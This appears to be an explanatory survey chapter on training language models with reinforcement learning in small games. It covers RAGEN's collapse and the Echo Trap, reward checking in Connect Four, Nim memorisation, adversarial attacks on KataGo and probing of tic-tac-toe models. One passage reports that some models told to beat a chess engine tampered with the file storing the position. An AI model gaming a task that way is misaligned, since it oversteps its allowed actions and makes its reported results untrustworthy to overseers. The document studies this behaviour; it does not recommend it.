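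### RAGEN and training on whole episodes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, studied this kind of instability more systematically. Their training scheme, StarPO (State-Thinking-Actions-Reward Policy Optimization), treats a whole episode as the unit of training. It maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)],$$

where the trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of an episode, with every state, piece of reasoning, action and reward, and $R(\tau)$ is its return. In each round, the model plays 16 episodes from each of 8 starting states, with at most 5 turns and 10 actions in an episode. StarPO can then use either PPO or GRPO for the update, and with GRPO the 16 whole episodes from one starting state form the group. (Other methods assign credit turn by turn.)

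Wang and colleagues used four environments. The simplest, Bandit, is a single choice between two options. "Phoenix" always gives a reward of 0.15, while "Dragon" gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Dragon has the higher average reward, although it usually gives less. Sokoban has one box on a six-by-six grid, with a reward of 10 for finishing and a penalty of 0.1 per action. FrozenLake has slippery ice and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent searches, clicks and tries to buy a product that matches a request. A half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 learned the first three, and a three-billion-parameter version learned WebShop.

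In Bandit and Sokoban, the models improved early and then collapsed. PPO reached higher scores than GRPO in both and collapsed later, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the critic's smoother estimates. In FrozenLake, GRPO was more stable than PPO, which they attribute to the critic's trouble valuing a state when the next step is mostly luck. Both methods worked on WebShop.

### The Echo Trap

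Before training, the model gave varied reasons for its choices in Bandit, such as the strength of dragons or the speed of a phoenix. By step 150, its answers had shrunk to near-copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon." Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training reinforces a phrase that has earned rewards, so the model produces it more often and the next round of training data contains more of it. SPIRAL's model similarly stopped writing out its reasoning when training lacked separate baselines for the two seats.

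The Bandit examples are weaker evidence of a fault than they appear. Dragon is the better option, so a model that always chooses it has found the best policy, and further reasoning would not improve its choice. The later fall in reward is better evidence, as are the Sokoban results, because the right move in Sokoban depends on the board. Reasoning there shrank from 307 to 90 tokens per response over 200 steps. Wang and colleagues also print an episode in which the model proposes to push the target instead of the box and still solves the puzzle. The reward for finishing reinforces such reasoning along with the moves.

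The most useful early warning of a failing run was the spread of returns among episodes from the same starting state. In FrozenLake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward did not fall until step 90. In Bandit, the spread was lowest around step 70, and the average reward peaked at step 120. In Sokoban, both fell together near step 10, so there was no warning. The spread can also be small because the model now succeeds every time, so a drop is a reason to inspect the run before stopping it. Spikes in the size of the gradient came later, and runs were unlikely to recover after them. Wang and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how varied the model's output is. It declined steadily in healthy runs and moved erratically in failing ones.

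The stabilised version, StarPO-S, keeps only the starting states with the widest spread of returns. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping three quarters of them delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it for the whole run. GRPO benefited less. The default is to keep a quarter, which leaves two of eight starting states in each round. StarPO-S also removes the penalty for drifting from the original model and raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so the probability of good actions can increase faster.

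Because each run took little compute, Wang and colleagues could also vary one setting at a time. With one action per turn, the model solved 12 percent of Sokoban puzzles. Success rose to 34 percent with six actions per turn and fell to 22 percent with seven. Each figure comes from 256 test puzzles, so the gap between one action and six is far too large to be sampling error in the test. A different training seed might still change which setting does best.

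StarPO-S, the stabilised method, stopped the collapse in Sokoban but did not teach the model to play well. A standard search program can solve these Sokoban boards, so Wang and colleagues trained a model to imitate 1,000 of its solutions. That model solved 74.6 percent of puzzles, compared with 20.3 percent for StarPO-S. Without the search program's solutions, it would have been hard to tell how far short StarPO-S fell. On FrozenLake the scores were close, at 23 and 21.8 percent, probably because a fixed plan is little use on slippery ice.

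### A correction to the warning signs

A year later, largely the same team found that entropy could miss the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe models whose reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the board. Such a model might have twenty ways of saying that it should move the box toward the target, and use them on every puzzle. They call this template collapse. If $X$ is the text the model reads and $Z$ the reasoning it writes, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

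$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

The last term, which researchers usually monitor, is the variety of the reasoning for a single input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input, and it can fall to zero while the last term stays high.

To estimate how much a model's reasoning depends on its input, Wang and colleagues compute the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning given each input in the batch. If the model is responding to the board, the reasoning should be most probable given the input that produced it. With eight inputs, guessing would pick the right one 12.5 percent of the time. In their experiments, this measure fell before the success rate did. Across runs, the best version of the measure had a correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between -0.11 and -0.14. A correlation of 0.39 still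 leaves most of the variation between runs unexplained.

They also explain why a narrow spread of returns does harm. Equal returns leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, and more generally the part of the gradient that comes from rewards satisfies

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}.$$

The terms that keep the model close to its original behaviour or keep its output varied don't shrink in the same way. They apply equally to every board, so when the rewards are uninformative they gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different boards.

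To test whether the variance of returns affects learning, Wang and colleagues sorted Sokoban boards by that variance and trained four models, each on one quarter of the boards. The models trained on the two high-variance quarters reached success rates of 21.1 and 19.5 percent, compared with 10.7 and 11.0 percent for the two low-variance quarters. This is good evidence that variance affects learning, since the researchers controlled it directly. Filtering out low-variance boards also helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. For the same three-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, the improvement ranged from 3 to about 20 percentage points across the paper's experiments.

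Filtering can also hurt performance. On FrozenLake with GRPO, it lowered the best success rate from 70.9 to 67.9 percent. In a related FrozenLake run, the starting states all had similar variance, so the filter discarded useful data more or less at random. When Wang and colleagues made the environment much more random, the benefit of filtering disappeared because a wide spread of returns then reflected luck. These experiments also cast some doubt on the earlier explanation for GRPO's success on FrozenLake. In the new version of the game, the player slips only 2 percent of the time, yet without filtering GRPO still did slightly better than PPO (70.9 versus 67.0 percent).

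Later researchers have adopted these environments. *Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new training method on Sokoban, FrozenLake, WebShop and an arithmetic puzzle from *RAGEN-2*. It rewards only success at the end of an episode, whereas the original Sokoban also rewards intermediate steps, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

### Checking a language model's rewards

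Researchers can also use small games to test the source of the rewards. Some training methods ask a language model to judge each move, which is useful when a task gives little feedback before the end. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) had the language model GLM score 9,954 moves in Connect Four and compared the scores with those of a program that checks tactics exactly. The program recognises immediate wins, necessary blocks, new threats, and moves that let the opponent win on the next turn. GLM's score had the correct sign for 7,942 moves, or 79.8 percent. But it gave positive scores to 556 of the 3,444 avoidable mistakes, about one in six, so training on its scores would have encouraged those mistakes.

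The program had also made mistakes. In a trial review of ten moves, a human found two that the program had labeled good blocks but GLM had correctly scored as bad. The program credited any move in a column where the opponent was about to win, without checking whether the opponent could still win elsewhere. In one of the two positions, the block gave the opponent a new winning square directly above it.

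Luan and colleagues rewrote the check to try every reply and found 203 wrong labels. They also put 471 moves in a separate class because every legal move in those positions loses to the next reply. GLM's agreement rose only from 79.0 to 79.8 percent, but some individual judgments reversed. The corrected program still looks only one reply ahead, so it can count a move that loses by force in ten turns as neutral. The 79.8 percent therefore measures tactical accuracy rather than agreement with perfect play, even though Connect Four is solved.

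A separate experiment shows that a reward can strongly affect learning without helping. Luan and colleagues trained a small neural network, without a language model, using only the result of each game as its reward, and it won 57.2 percent of its test games. When they added move-by-move rewards from the older, faulty program, it won 46.7 percent. When they reversed the sign of those added rewards, it won 2.8 percent, so the network was clearly learning from them.

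Repeated runs and training logs exposed further problems that a win rate alone would not have revealed. With three training seeds, adding GLM's rewards to a Qwen player seemed to lower its win rate by 5.6 percentage points. Seven more seeds gave differences from -17.2 to +16.7 points, with an average close to zero. The original deficit of ten wins came from one sequence of moves repeated ten times. The model had tried to play in a full column, and after three failed attempts the software chose a legal column for it, missing an immediate win. Luan and colleagues had also described an update that makes moves from lost games less likely, but the training logs showed that the program made a teacher's moves more likely even when every game in the batch was a loss.

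### Faults of the method and faults of the toy

A collapse in Sokoban may be due more to the game than to the training method. The puzzles are repetitive, and small models start with little relevant knowledge and solve many boards either every time or never. All of these narrow the spread of returns. Wang and colleagues included WebShop partly for this reason, and the training that collapsed in Bandit and Sokoban kept improving there. They suggest that the model had already learned a good deal about shopping and product descriptions, so it started with a high success rate.

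This comparison alone doesn't settle the matter, because the WebShop model was six times as large and its training stopped after 100 steps. The gradient spikes in Bandit and Sokoban came at steps 170 and 110, so the WebShop run might also have collapsed if it had lasted as long. The spread of returns is more informative, because a narrow spread is the suspected cause of collapse and researchers can measure it in both the games and WebShop. In WebShop the spread stayed wide throughout training, and filtering made little difference, as the explanation predicts. The risk of collapse therefore depends on both method and task, and GRPO and PPO are at risk wherever repeated attempts at the same task nearly always earn the same reward.

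Some serious tasks meet that condition. Chen and colleagues found that about half of their groups of attempts at software repairs had no variation in reward. After they added a small reward for following instructions, scored by another language model, that share fell from 50 to 27.5 percent and the success rate rose from 36.3 to 38.2 percent. This was a single run, and the new reward may have helped in ways other than adding variation, but the result suggests that a problem measured on toy puzzles also matters in practical work.

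Small games can also hide faults in a training method. Chen and colleagues use the name Echo Trap for a different problem, attempts that run past 60 turns without solving the task. In one of their runs, the average number of turns grew from about 36 to 76 while the success rate was still rising. RAGEN's episodes end after five turns, so this could not have happened there. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search for and combine information, describes another cause of collapse, "void turns", in which the model produces neither a usable tool call nor an answer. The survey traces these errors largely to tool outputs unlike anything in the model's earlier training. Sokoban has no tools, so a method that works there can still fail in this way.

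## The case that fixed rules and few positions limit what can be concluded

Sokoban differs from practical work in more than its lack of tools, and some researchers think the differences are large enough that results from small games don't carry over to other work. In a game with few positions, a model can succeed by memorizing them, and fixed rules remove much of what makes other work hard. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, the computer scientist Søren Riis argues that impressive performance alone doesn't prove that a system has learned the underlying principle.

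### How many positions a model can meet

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions, including the empty board and all finished games, and 4,520 of them are unfinished. SPIRAL's training lasts 51,200 turns. If all of these were tic-tac-toe turns spread evenly over the unfinished positions, each position would come up about 11 times. Counting rotations and reflections as the same position leaves 627 unfinished positions, so a model that treated equivalent positions alike would see each one about 80 times.

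Actual visits are much less even. At eight turns per game, the run contains 6,400 games, all starting from the empty board. The 72 boards with two marks come up about 90 times each on average, while the 1,372 unfinished boards with six marks average fewer than five. Some of these may never appear, because self-play mostly samples moves the model is already likely to make. A memorised table would therefore be most reliable in the opening.

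Even in a small game, training must also last long enough to cover all the positions. In *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022), the language model BERT learned three-heap Nim from sets of 20 games. The version used has 1,331 positions, and 20 games contain perhaps 130 different moves, which cover about a tenth of those positions.

Connect Four is far larger. John Tromp counted about 4.5 trillion positions on its standard board, and Böck (2025) confirmed his counts in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*. A run of 51,200 turns could reach at most one in 88 million of these positions.

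*The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) gives an estimate well below the 10<sup>47</sup> that Plaat quotes. Tromp built a numbered list of 8.7 × 10<sup>45</sup> arrangements that includes every legal position, and drew two million at random. For each one, Tromp and other programmers looked for either a game that leads to it or a proof that no such game exists. About 5.5 percent of the sample was legal, which gives the figure in the title with a margin of error below 1 percent.

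Connect Four is still small enough to solve and store in a lookup table. Böck's program ran for 47 hours on one processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte file containing the result of every position under best play. The file merges groups of positions that share an answer, so it needs only about 0.16 bits per position. A model with four billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 8 gigabytes, which is too small to hold Böck's file but ample for all of tic-tac-toe.

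A model can have room for a table without having learned one. Nagar and Tan's solver-labelled boards offered close to ideal conditions for memorising, but in the full games that their model completed, it chose an optimal move only 77 percent of the time. Their strict scoring of slow wins may account for part of the shortfall. The model still drew all 16 games against one of the lighter frontier models, so many of its errors did not show in those results.

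### A table or a rule

*Nemobot Games* (2026), a paper on building game-playing agents with language models, uses Claude Shannon's classification of game-playing machines. Some look moves up in a dictionary, some apply an exact formula, and some follow general principles, as chess programs do. Nim is the standard example of a game with a formula, and it is small enough that the formula can be compared with a dictionary.

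Nim with starting heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 objects has only 384 positions (2 × 4 × 6 × 8), because the first heap can hold 0 or 1 objects, the second 0 to 3, and so on. The player to move loses in 48 of them against perfect play, so a lookup table for perfect play needs only one winning move for each of the other 336.

The rule is to combine the heap sizes by exclusive or, written ⊕, which is the binary addition without carrying described earlier. The player to move loses if the result is zero. Since 1 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 7 = 0, the first player loses against best play. Suppose this player takes three objects from the heap of 7, leaving 4:

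```
1   001
3   011
5   101
4   100
    ---
    011  = 3
```

To bring the result back to zero, the reply must change some heap of size $h$ to $h \oplus 3$. That would turn 1 into 2, 3 into 0, 5 into 6, and 4 into 7. Only the change from 3 to 0 removes objects, so the only winning reply is to take the whole heap of 3.

The same procedure works for heaps of any size. Heaps of 9, 12 and 20 combine to 17, and the winning move cuts the 20 to 5. The 384-position table has no entry for this position. But the table and the rule can give the same move in every one of the original positions, so only a test on larger heaps can distinguish them.

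Neural networks can contain either kind of solution. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights come directly from the Nim rule, without training. It has 4,323 parameters and gives the right answer in all 512 positions with three heaps of up to seven objects. The same method needs a stored entry for every position in Wythoff's game, where a player may also take equal numbers from both heaps. Wythoff's game also has a short mathematical solution, so a short rule can still be hard to build into a network.

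### What happened when networks learned Nim

In *Regarding Deep Learning/NIM*, the mathematical logician Harvey Friedman (2022) proposed starting with small Nim positions and increasing the number and size of the heaps to see when a program discovers the rule for perfect play. He expected that the programs mastering chess and Go at the time would probably fall short.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) used self-play to train a separate AlphaZero-style program for each of three boards, with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps start at 1, 3, 5 and so on. The experiment therefore measures how learning changes with board size, but doesn't test whether one trained program can handle larger heaps.

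| Heaps | Positions | Winner predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

The player to move can win in exactly 90 percent of the five-heap positions, so a network that always predicted a win would also score 90 percent. The network's choice of moves is better evidence than these percentages. It chose winning moves far more often than random play did on five heaps, but hardly more often than random play on seven.

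The network's choices in individual positions also suggest memorisation. From the five-heap opening (1, 3, 5, 7, 9), the winning move is to take the entire heap of 9, and the network gave it a probability of 97.9 percent. If the heap of 7 is reduced to 5, the only winning move is to take seven objects from the heap of 9. The network instead gave taking eight a probability of 97.4 percent, and four million simulated continuations did not correct the mistake.

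Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. A Nim game that starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1 shows how much more an expert may have to learn. A champion only needs to learn to take the whole heap of 2 on the first move, because every move after that removes a heap of 1. An expert must be able to tell whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even.

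Two control experiments suggest that the exclusive-or rule was the obstacle. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables on the small five-heap board, the program chose the right move about twice as often. They also tried a version in which each player owns certain heaps, so the best strategy is to take one object at a time. The network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training, so self-play and search were working.

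*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) found that extra information can make the rule much easier to learn. The network learned from correct moves, without self-play, on boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 objects. It found a winning move about 8 percent of the time when it saw only the current board, but its accuracy eventually rose above 99.9 percent when it also saw the previous board.

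The previous board helps because every training example starts from a position where the heaps combine to zero. The opponent then changes one heap, and the old and new sizes of that heap are enough to work out what the reply must cancel. In the earlier example the opponent changed 7 to 4, and 7 ⊕ 4 = 3, the same result as combining all four heaps. The network trained on 800,000 examples from a game with about 10<sup>24</sup> positions, so it can't have stored the answers one by one. But Riis tested only one board size with one random seed, and the method does not find a winning first move from an arbitrary position.

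Early in training, the network had learned only part of this rule. At 54 percent accuracy, nearly all its wrong moves had the correct change in every binary digit except the last. *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics*, by Villani, Daniels and colleagues, reports that language models can similarly stall at a coarser version of the Nim strategy. With one heap and a limit of three objects per turn, for example, the full strategy is to leave a multiple of four, and a coarser one is to leave any even number. Villani and colleagues found that the order of the training examples can implant such shortcuts or help the model avoid them.

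Other results with language models are weaker evidence of what these models can learn. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), most models reached no more than 20 percent accuracy at predicting the best Nim moves, but they had earlier been trained on patterns generated by simple rules, and most of their weights stayed frozen while they learned Nim.

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested existing models on Nim without training them. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all played optimally from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7. In this version, whoever takes the last object loses, which changes the strategy only near the end. The models may have calculated the exclusive or of the heap sizes in their reasoning, one heap at a time, or recalled good moves from their training text. Because the game has only 384 positions,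 the models' scores are not enough to tell which they did.

### Blind spots in a game too large to memorise

Go has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, and superhuman Go programs can also fail in unfamiliar ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker plays ordinary Go poorly, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its best-known method is to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring, which works because KataGo does not detect the danger in time. Human experts learned the method and beat strong programs with it.

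*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) later tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did little to reveal its blind spot because those opponents rarely steered the game into such positions. In tic-tac-toe, a researcher can rule out a blind spot of this kind by checking all 4,520 unfinished boards. A perfect score is therefore unusually strong evidence about tic-tac-toe, but much weaker evidence about how the same training method will behave in a task where most situations go unchecked.

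### What other tasks add

Plaat writes that *Learning to Play* is about one kind of intelligence, the kind needed for two-player games of tactics and strategy. Such games leave out parts of a large programming job like the one Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). One engineer supervised Anthropic's model Claude as it converted Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript, to Rust in 11 days.

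| | Tic-tac-toe | Converting a large program |
|---|---|---|
| State | Nine visible squares | Too much code to view at once, and users' machines are out of sight |
| Rules | Fixed and fully stated | Users may rely on behaviour that nobody documented, and outside software can change |
| Actions | At most nine | Any edit to any file, and many possible commands |
| Goal | The reward is the result of the game | Passing tests only approximates a working program |
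| Length | At most five turns for one player | Days |

Small games lack several difficulties that general agents can face. When some information is hidden, the visible state doesn't determine the best action. When the set of actions is open-ended, a program can't list and compare them all. When the reward only approximates the goal, an agent can get a high score for work that nobody wanted. In a task lasting 11 days, an agent that took one action a minute would take almost 16,000 actions, and it would have to remember why it took the early ones.

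Fixed rules also make it hard to tell whether a system has learned anything beyond one game. *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (2026) points out that DeepMind trained separate copies of AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go. For a study of altered chess rules, DeepMind trained a new copy from scratch for each alteration. These experiments don't show whether one program could have learned them all. Language models begin with broader knowledge, but narrow training can weaken this advantage. Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead say in *LLM Game Rule Understanding Through Out-of-Distribution Fine-Tuning* that further training on one set of rules improves a model's grasp of those rules but makes it worse at generalising to others.

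Chess becomes a different task when the model can do more than choose a move. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave language models access to a computer and told them to beat a strong chess engine. Some models sometimes tampered with the game, for example by changing the file that stored the position. The rules of chess were the same, but the models could also edit files, so a recorded win was no longer proof of good play. An ordinary tic-tac-toe environment accepts only the name of a free square, so a model that never cheats there may just have no way to cheat.

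### From small games and small models to general agents

Claims about general agents usually extrapolate in two separate ways, from a game to other tasks and from small models to frontier models (the most capable available). Most of the training experiments described so far used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

In Rada and Lisý's tests, perfect play at Nim was a poor guide to play at Connect Four, so skill at each game needs separate evidence. Their three strongest models made no mistakes at Nim, where the small model GPT-5 nano chose an optimal move 95.5 percent of the time. But the same three models lost every game of Connect Four against a tree-search program, after an average of only 10.3 moves of their own. Each played only ten games against the program, so they might still win occasionally, and newer models may do better.

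SPIRAL's gains were smallest for a model that had already trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Frontier models have had far more training of this kind, so they may benefit even less. They could also benefit more, if a stronger model learns more general lessons from the same games. Experiments on small models can't show which will happen.

A single reliable success in a small game is enough to show that an effect is possible. Liu and colleagues' tic-tac-toe run, for example, shows that a model's mathematics scores can rise after training on a game that contains no mathematics problems. The game's small number of positions doesn't change that result, but the result doesn't show what caused the rise or whether another model would benefit.

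A model's failure at a game refutes only claims that cover that model and that game. Zhou and Riis's seven-heap result counts against the claim that AlphaZero-style training can master any game with a simple solution using modest computing resources. It is much weaker evidence about a language model that can write out the exclusive-or calculation step by step. Riis makes a similar point about the theory of Nim, noting that a network that fails on one board size may still be able to represent the rule, and that success on a finite test doesn't prove mastery of the game.

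Results from 2026 give little support to the idea that a model that fails at a simple game must also fail at harder work. Claude helped convert half a million lines of code that year, while other leading models lost quickly at Connect Four. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but a task with simple rules isn't necessarily easy for a language model.

### Changing the rules, the size and the notation

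Defenders of small games can answer much of the argument about memorisation by changing the games. Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This grid shows why the two games are equivalent:

```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

When the numbers 1 to 9 are arranged in a 3-by-3 magic square, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so claiming a number is the same as marking its square in tic-tac-toe. A harder version adds 5 to every number and raises the target to 30. In that version, only about a quarter of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's reasoning summaries mentioned tic-tac-toe, yet the model chose optimal moves 99.1 percent of the time, up from 95.6 percent on the ordinary board. GPT-5 nano fell from 88.0 to 78.5 percent, and the open model GPT-OSS fell from 90.1 to 77.9. Familiar notation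 therefore seems to matter for some models but not others.

The disguised game has the same 5,478 positions, so it tests whether a model depends on the notation but not whether it can play a larger game. Other test sets change more. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) uses five games related to Nim, with modifiable prompts, and GameSmith by Li and colleagues varies both rules and board sizes. A Nim experiment could train a model on heaps of up to 7 and test it on heaps of up to 100. The exclusive-or rule would still work on the larger heaps, which a table of the training positions would not cover.

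Researchers can also add some of the missing features, such as hidden information or a rule that the player has to discover. Each addition makes the game more like other tasks but removes some of the exact answers that made the game attractive. If one Nim heap is hidden, for example, the player can no longer calculate the exclusive or of the heap sizes, and there may be no move that wins for every possible size of the hidden heap.

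## Does good play show planning?

A player plans when it chooses a move by working out the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It can also find good moves without planning, by remembering the position or reacting to a local cue such as two enemy marks in a line. In many positions most legal moves are good, so knowing the rules is usually enough to play a good one.

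The difference shows up in positions like this one, with O to move:

```
X 2 3
4 O 6
7 8 X
```

Suppose X holds squares 1 and 9 in tic-tac-toe, numbered row by row, and O holds the centre and moves next. O has no threat to block, and any free square would give it two in a row with the third square open. If O takes 3, X has to block at 7, which creates threats at both 4 and 8, so O loses. If O takes 2, X has to block at 8, and O can then answer each threat in turn and draw. A rule such as "make two in a row" doesn't distinguish these moves, but looking three turns ahead does. However, four of the six free squares are safe, so a random player would avoid the trap two-thirds of the time, and a player who has seen it before can avoid it from memory. Good moves are therefore weak evidence of planning, and researchers have looked for better evidence in unfamiliar positions, the model's internal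 computations and the reasoning it writes.

### What small models learned from a solver

Nagar and Tan used all three kinds of evidence. They trained models of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO on tic-tac-toe boards that a solver had labelled. The best model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, named a best move on 8.0 percent of boards before training and 75.6 percent after. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 42.1 percent, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached 27.3 percent.

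Part of the improvement came from ending the Qwen model's forfeits for illegal moves, but that doesn't explain all of it. On boards with five or more legal moves, the trained model found a best move 63.6 percent of the time, compared with the 39.2 percent expected from choosing legal moves at random. In full games, 77 percent of its moves were optimal, but it still lost 84 of 154 games, all to stronger frontier models, in a game that a perfect player never loses.

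A player that looks ahead should do best when the board is nearly full, because there is little left to work out. The model instead did better, relative to random play, on emptier boards. With one or two legal moves left, it scored 83.1 percent and random play scored 76.0, so it closed about 30 percent of the gap between random and perfect play. With five or more moves left, it closed 40 percent.

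Nagar and Tan also tested whether the model had memorised the answers. Most tic-tac-toe boards have seven other versions that differ only by rotation or reflection, and a random split of the data puts at least one of these versions in the training set for every test board. In a second experiment, they therefore kept all versions of each board together, so that no test board was a rotation or reflection of a training board. The model scored 72.9 percent on the training boards and 71.9 percent on the new ones, which is good evidence against memorising boards one by one.

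However, the model had not learned that related boards are the same position. It chose corresponding moves on only about 57 percent of related pairs, whether or not it had trained on that family. Some mismatches are harmless, because a board may have several best moves. When each board in a pair has only one best move, a planner would always choose corresponding moves, but the model did so on 60 to 63 percent of pairs. This is better than independent guesses would do, since a model that is right on 62 percent of such boards would be right on both boards in only 38 percent of pairs if its successes were unrelated. The model seems to have learned cues that work on many new boards but depend on orientation, possibly because a description of the board lists the squares of a row together and those of a column apart.

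The model's accuracy also fell from 73 to 44 percent when the prompt drew the board in characters instead of describing it in words. Nagar and Tan take this as a sign that the model lacks an abstract understanding of the board. The drop is weaker evidence about planning, because even a model that can look ahead well will choose badly if it misreads the board.

### Reading the model's activations

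To find out what training had changed inside the model, Nagar and Tan used probes. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property of the board from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Property of the board | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
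| How far the game has gone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Patterns along a row, column or diagonal | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| Strategic situation, such as a forced win or a need to block | 0.686 | 0.684 |

A more flexible probe identified the strategic situation slightly better, scoring 0.75 before training and 0.73 after. Scores were similarly flat across training in all three models. Training did change how the best model arranged the information. Its middle layers separated boards mainly by whose turn it was before training, and mainly by how full the boards were afterwards.

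The untrained model carried as much strategic information as the trained one, though it played terribly. This information should have increased if training had taught the model to work out forced wins before answering. Nagar and Tan conclude that training made the model rely more heavily on facts stated in the prompt.

Probes show what information is present but not whether the model uses it, so Nagar and Tan tested this by changing the model's activations. They built 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one enemy mark but have different single best moves. While the model processed one board, at the point where it gives its answer, they replaced its activations with those from the other board. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the intervention. Activations from an unrelated board made the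 model play that board's move in only 12 cases, and the same swap at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

This test is convincing evidence that the decision is located in the late layers, but much weaker evidence of how the model reached it. The activations may already contain the chosen move by layer 25, in which case swapping it would have the same effect whether the model had found it by lookahead or by a cue.

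### Lookahead in the written reasoning

The main objection to the probe results is about timing. Nagar and Tan read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. A language model can do one step of a calculation in text, read it back and do the next, so lookahead might take place entirely after the measurement. They acknowledge this limit, and they print examples in which the model does write out plans. In one, O is to move:

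```
O O X
X X 6
7 O X
```

The model writes that O should take 6, that X will then have to block at 5, and that this forces a win. But X already holds 5 and is threatening to win at both 6 and 7, so O loses after either move. Nagar and Tan note that the chosen move is optimal, though both moves count as optimal here, so the errors at every step of the plan don't affect the move's rating.

In another example, X is to move:

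```
1 O X
X 5 X
O 8 O
```

The model correctly takes 5, which completes the middle row, but its explanation is that 5 helps to win along the diagonal from 1 to 9, where O already has a mark. In both cases the written plan can't be what made the move good. A few examples don't show how often this happens, and a stronger test would alter the reasoning and check whether the move changes. The examples still weaken the objection, because it depends on the missing lookahead being in the text.

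The objection is stronger for larger models. Rada and Lisý had two of OpenAI's smaller models play tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent at three settings of reasoning effort. GPT-5 nano chose optimal moves 73.1 percent of the time at low effort and 88.0 percent at high effort, while its output grew from about 1,055 to 7,248 tokens per move. GPT-5 mini improved from 75.8 to 92.2 percent. The longer text evidently helps the models choose better moves, although some of the benefit may come from rereading the board instead of looking ahead.

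Even when a model reasons correctly, it may not act on its reasoning. Schmied and colleagues measured this on a simpler problem, in which a model repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. A standard method scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, and presses the button with the highest score. The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It correctly worked out which button to press 87 percent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried.

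The button problem has no opponent, and Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so the size of the gap may differ in board games or current models. The experiment does show that a correct written calculation does not prove that the model used it to choose its action. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap, since it rewards the action itself, but it also depended on written reasoning. A small Gemma 2 trained on the button problem without written reasoning barely matched an untrained one that wrote its reasoning out.

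### Chess and the missing board

Chess requires much more planning than tic-tac-toe. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could teach language models to plan in chess. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. The prompt contained the board and the legal moves, and the model had to reason and then name one move.

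The study compared two rewards. The sparse one gave 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The dense one gave the probability of winning after the move, as estimated by a chess network that solves 95.4 percent of such puzzles. Suppose the model samples four moves, none of them the solution, with winning chances of 30, 45, 45 and 60 percent. With the sparse reward, all four score 0, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. With the dense reward, their advantages are -1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the model learns to prefer the best of the four.

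The dense reward usually worked better, and two of the three models failed to learn at all with the sparse reward. But every model levelled off at solving 25 to 30 percent of the puzzles. A chess program rated 1800, about the strength of a good club player, solves 66.5 percent.

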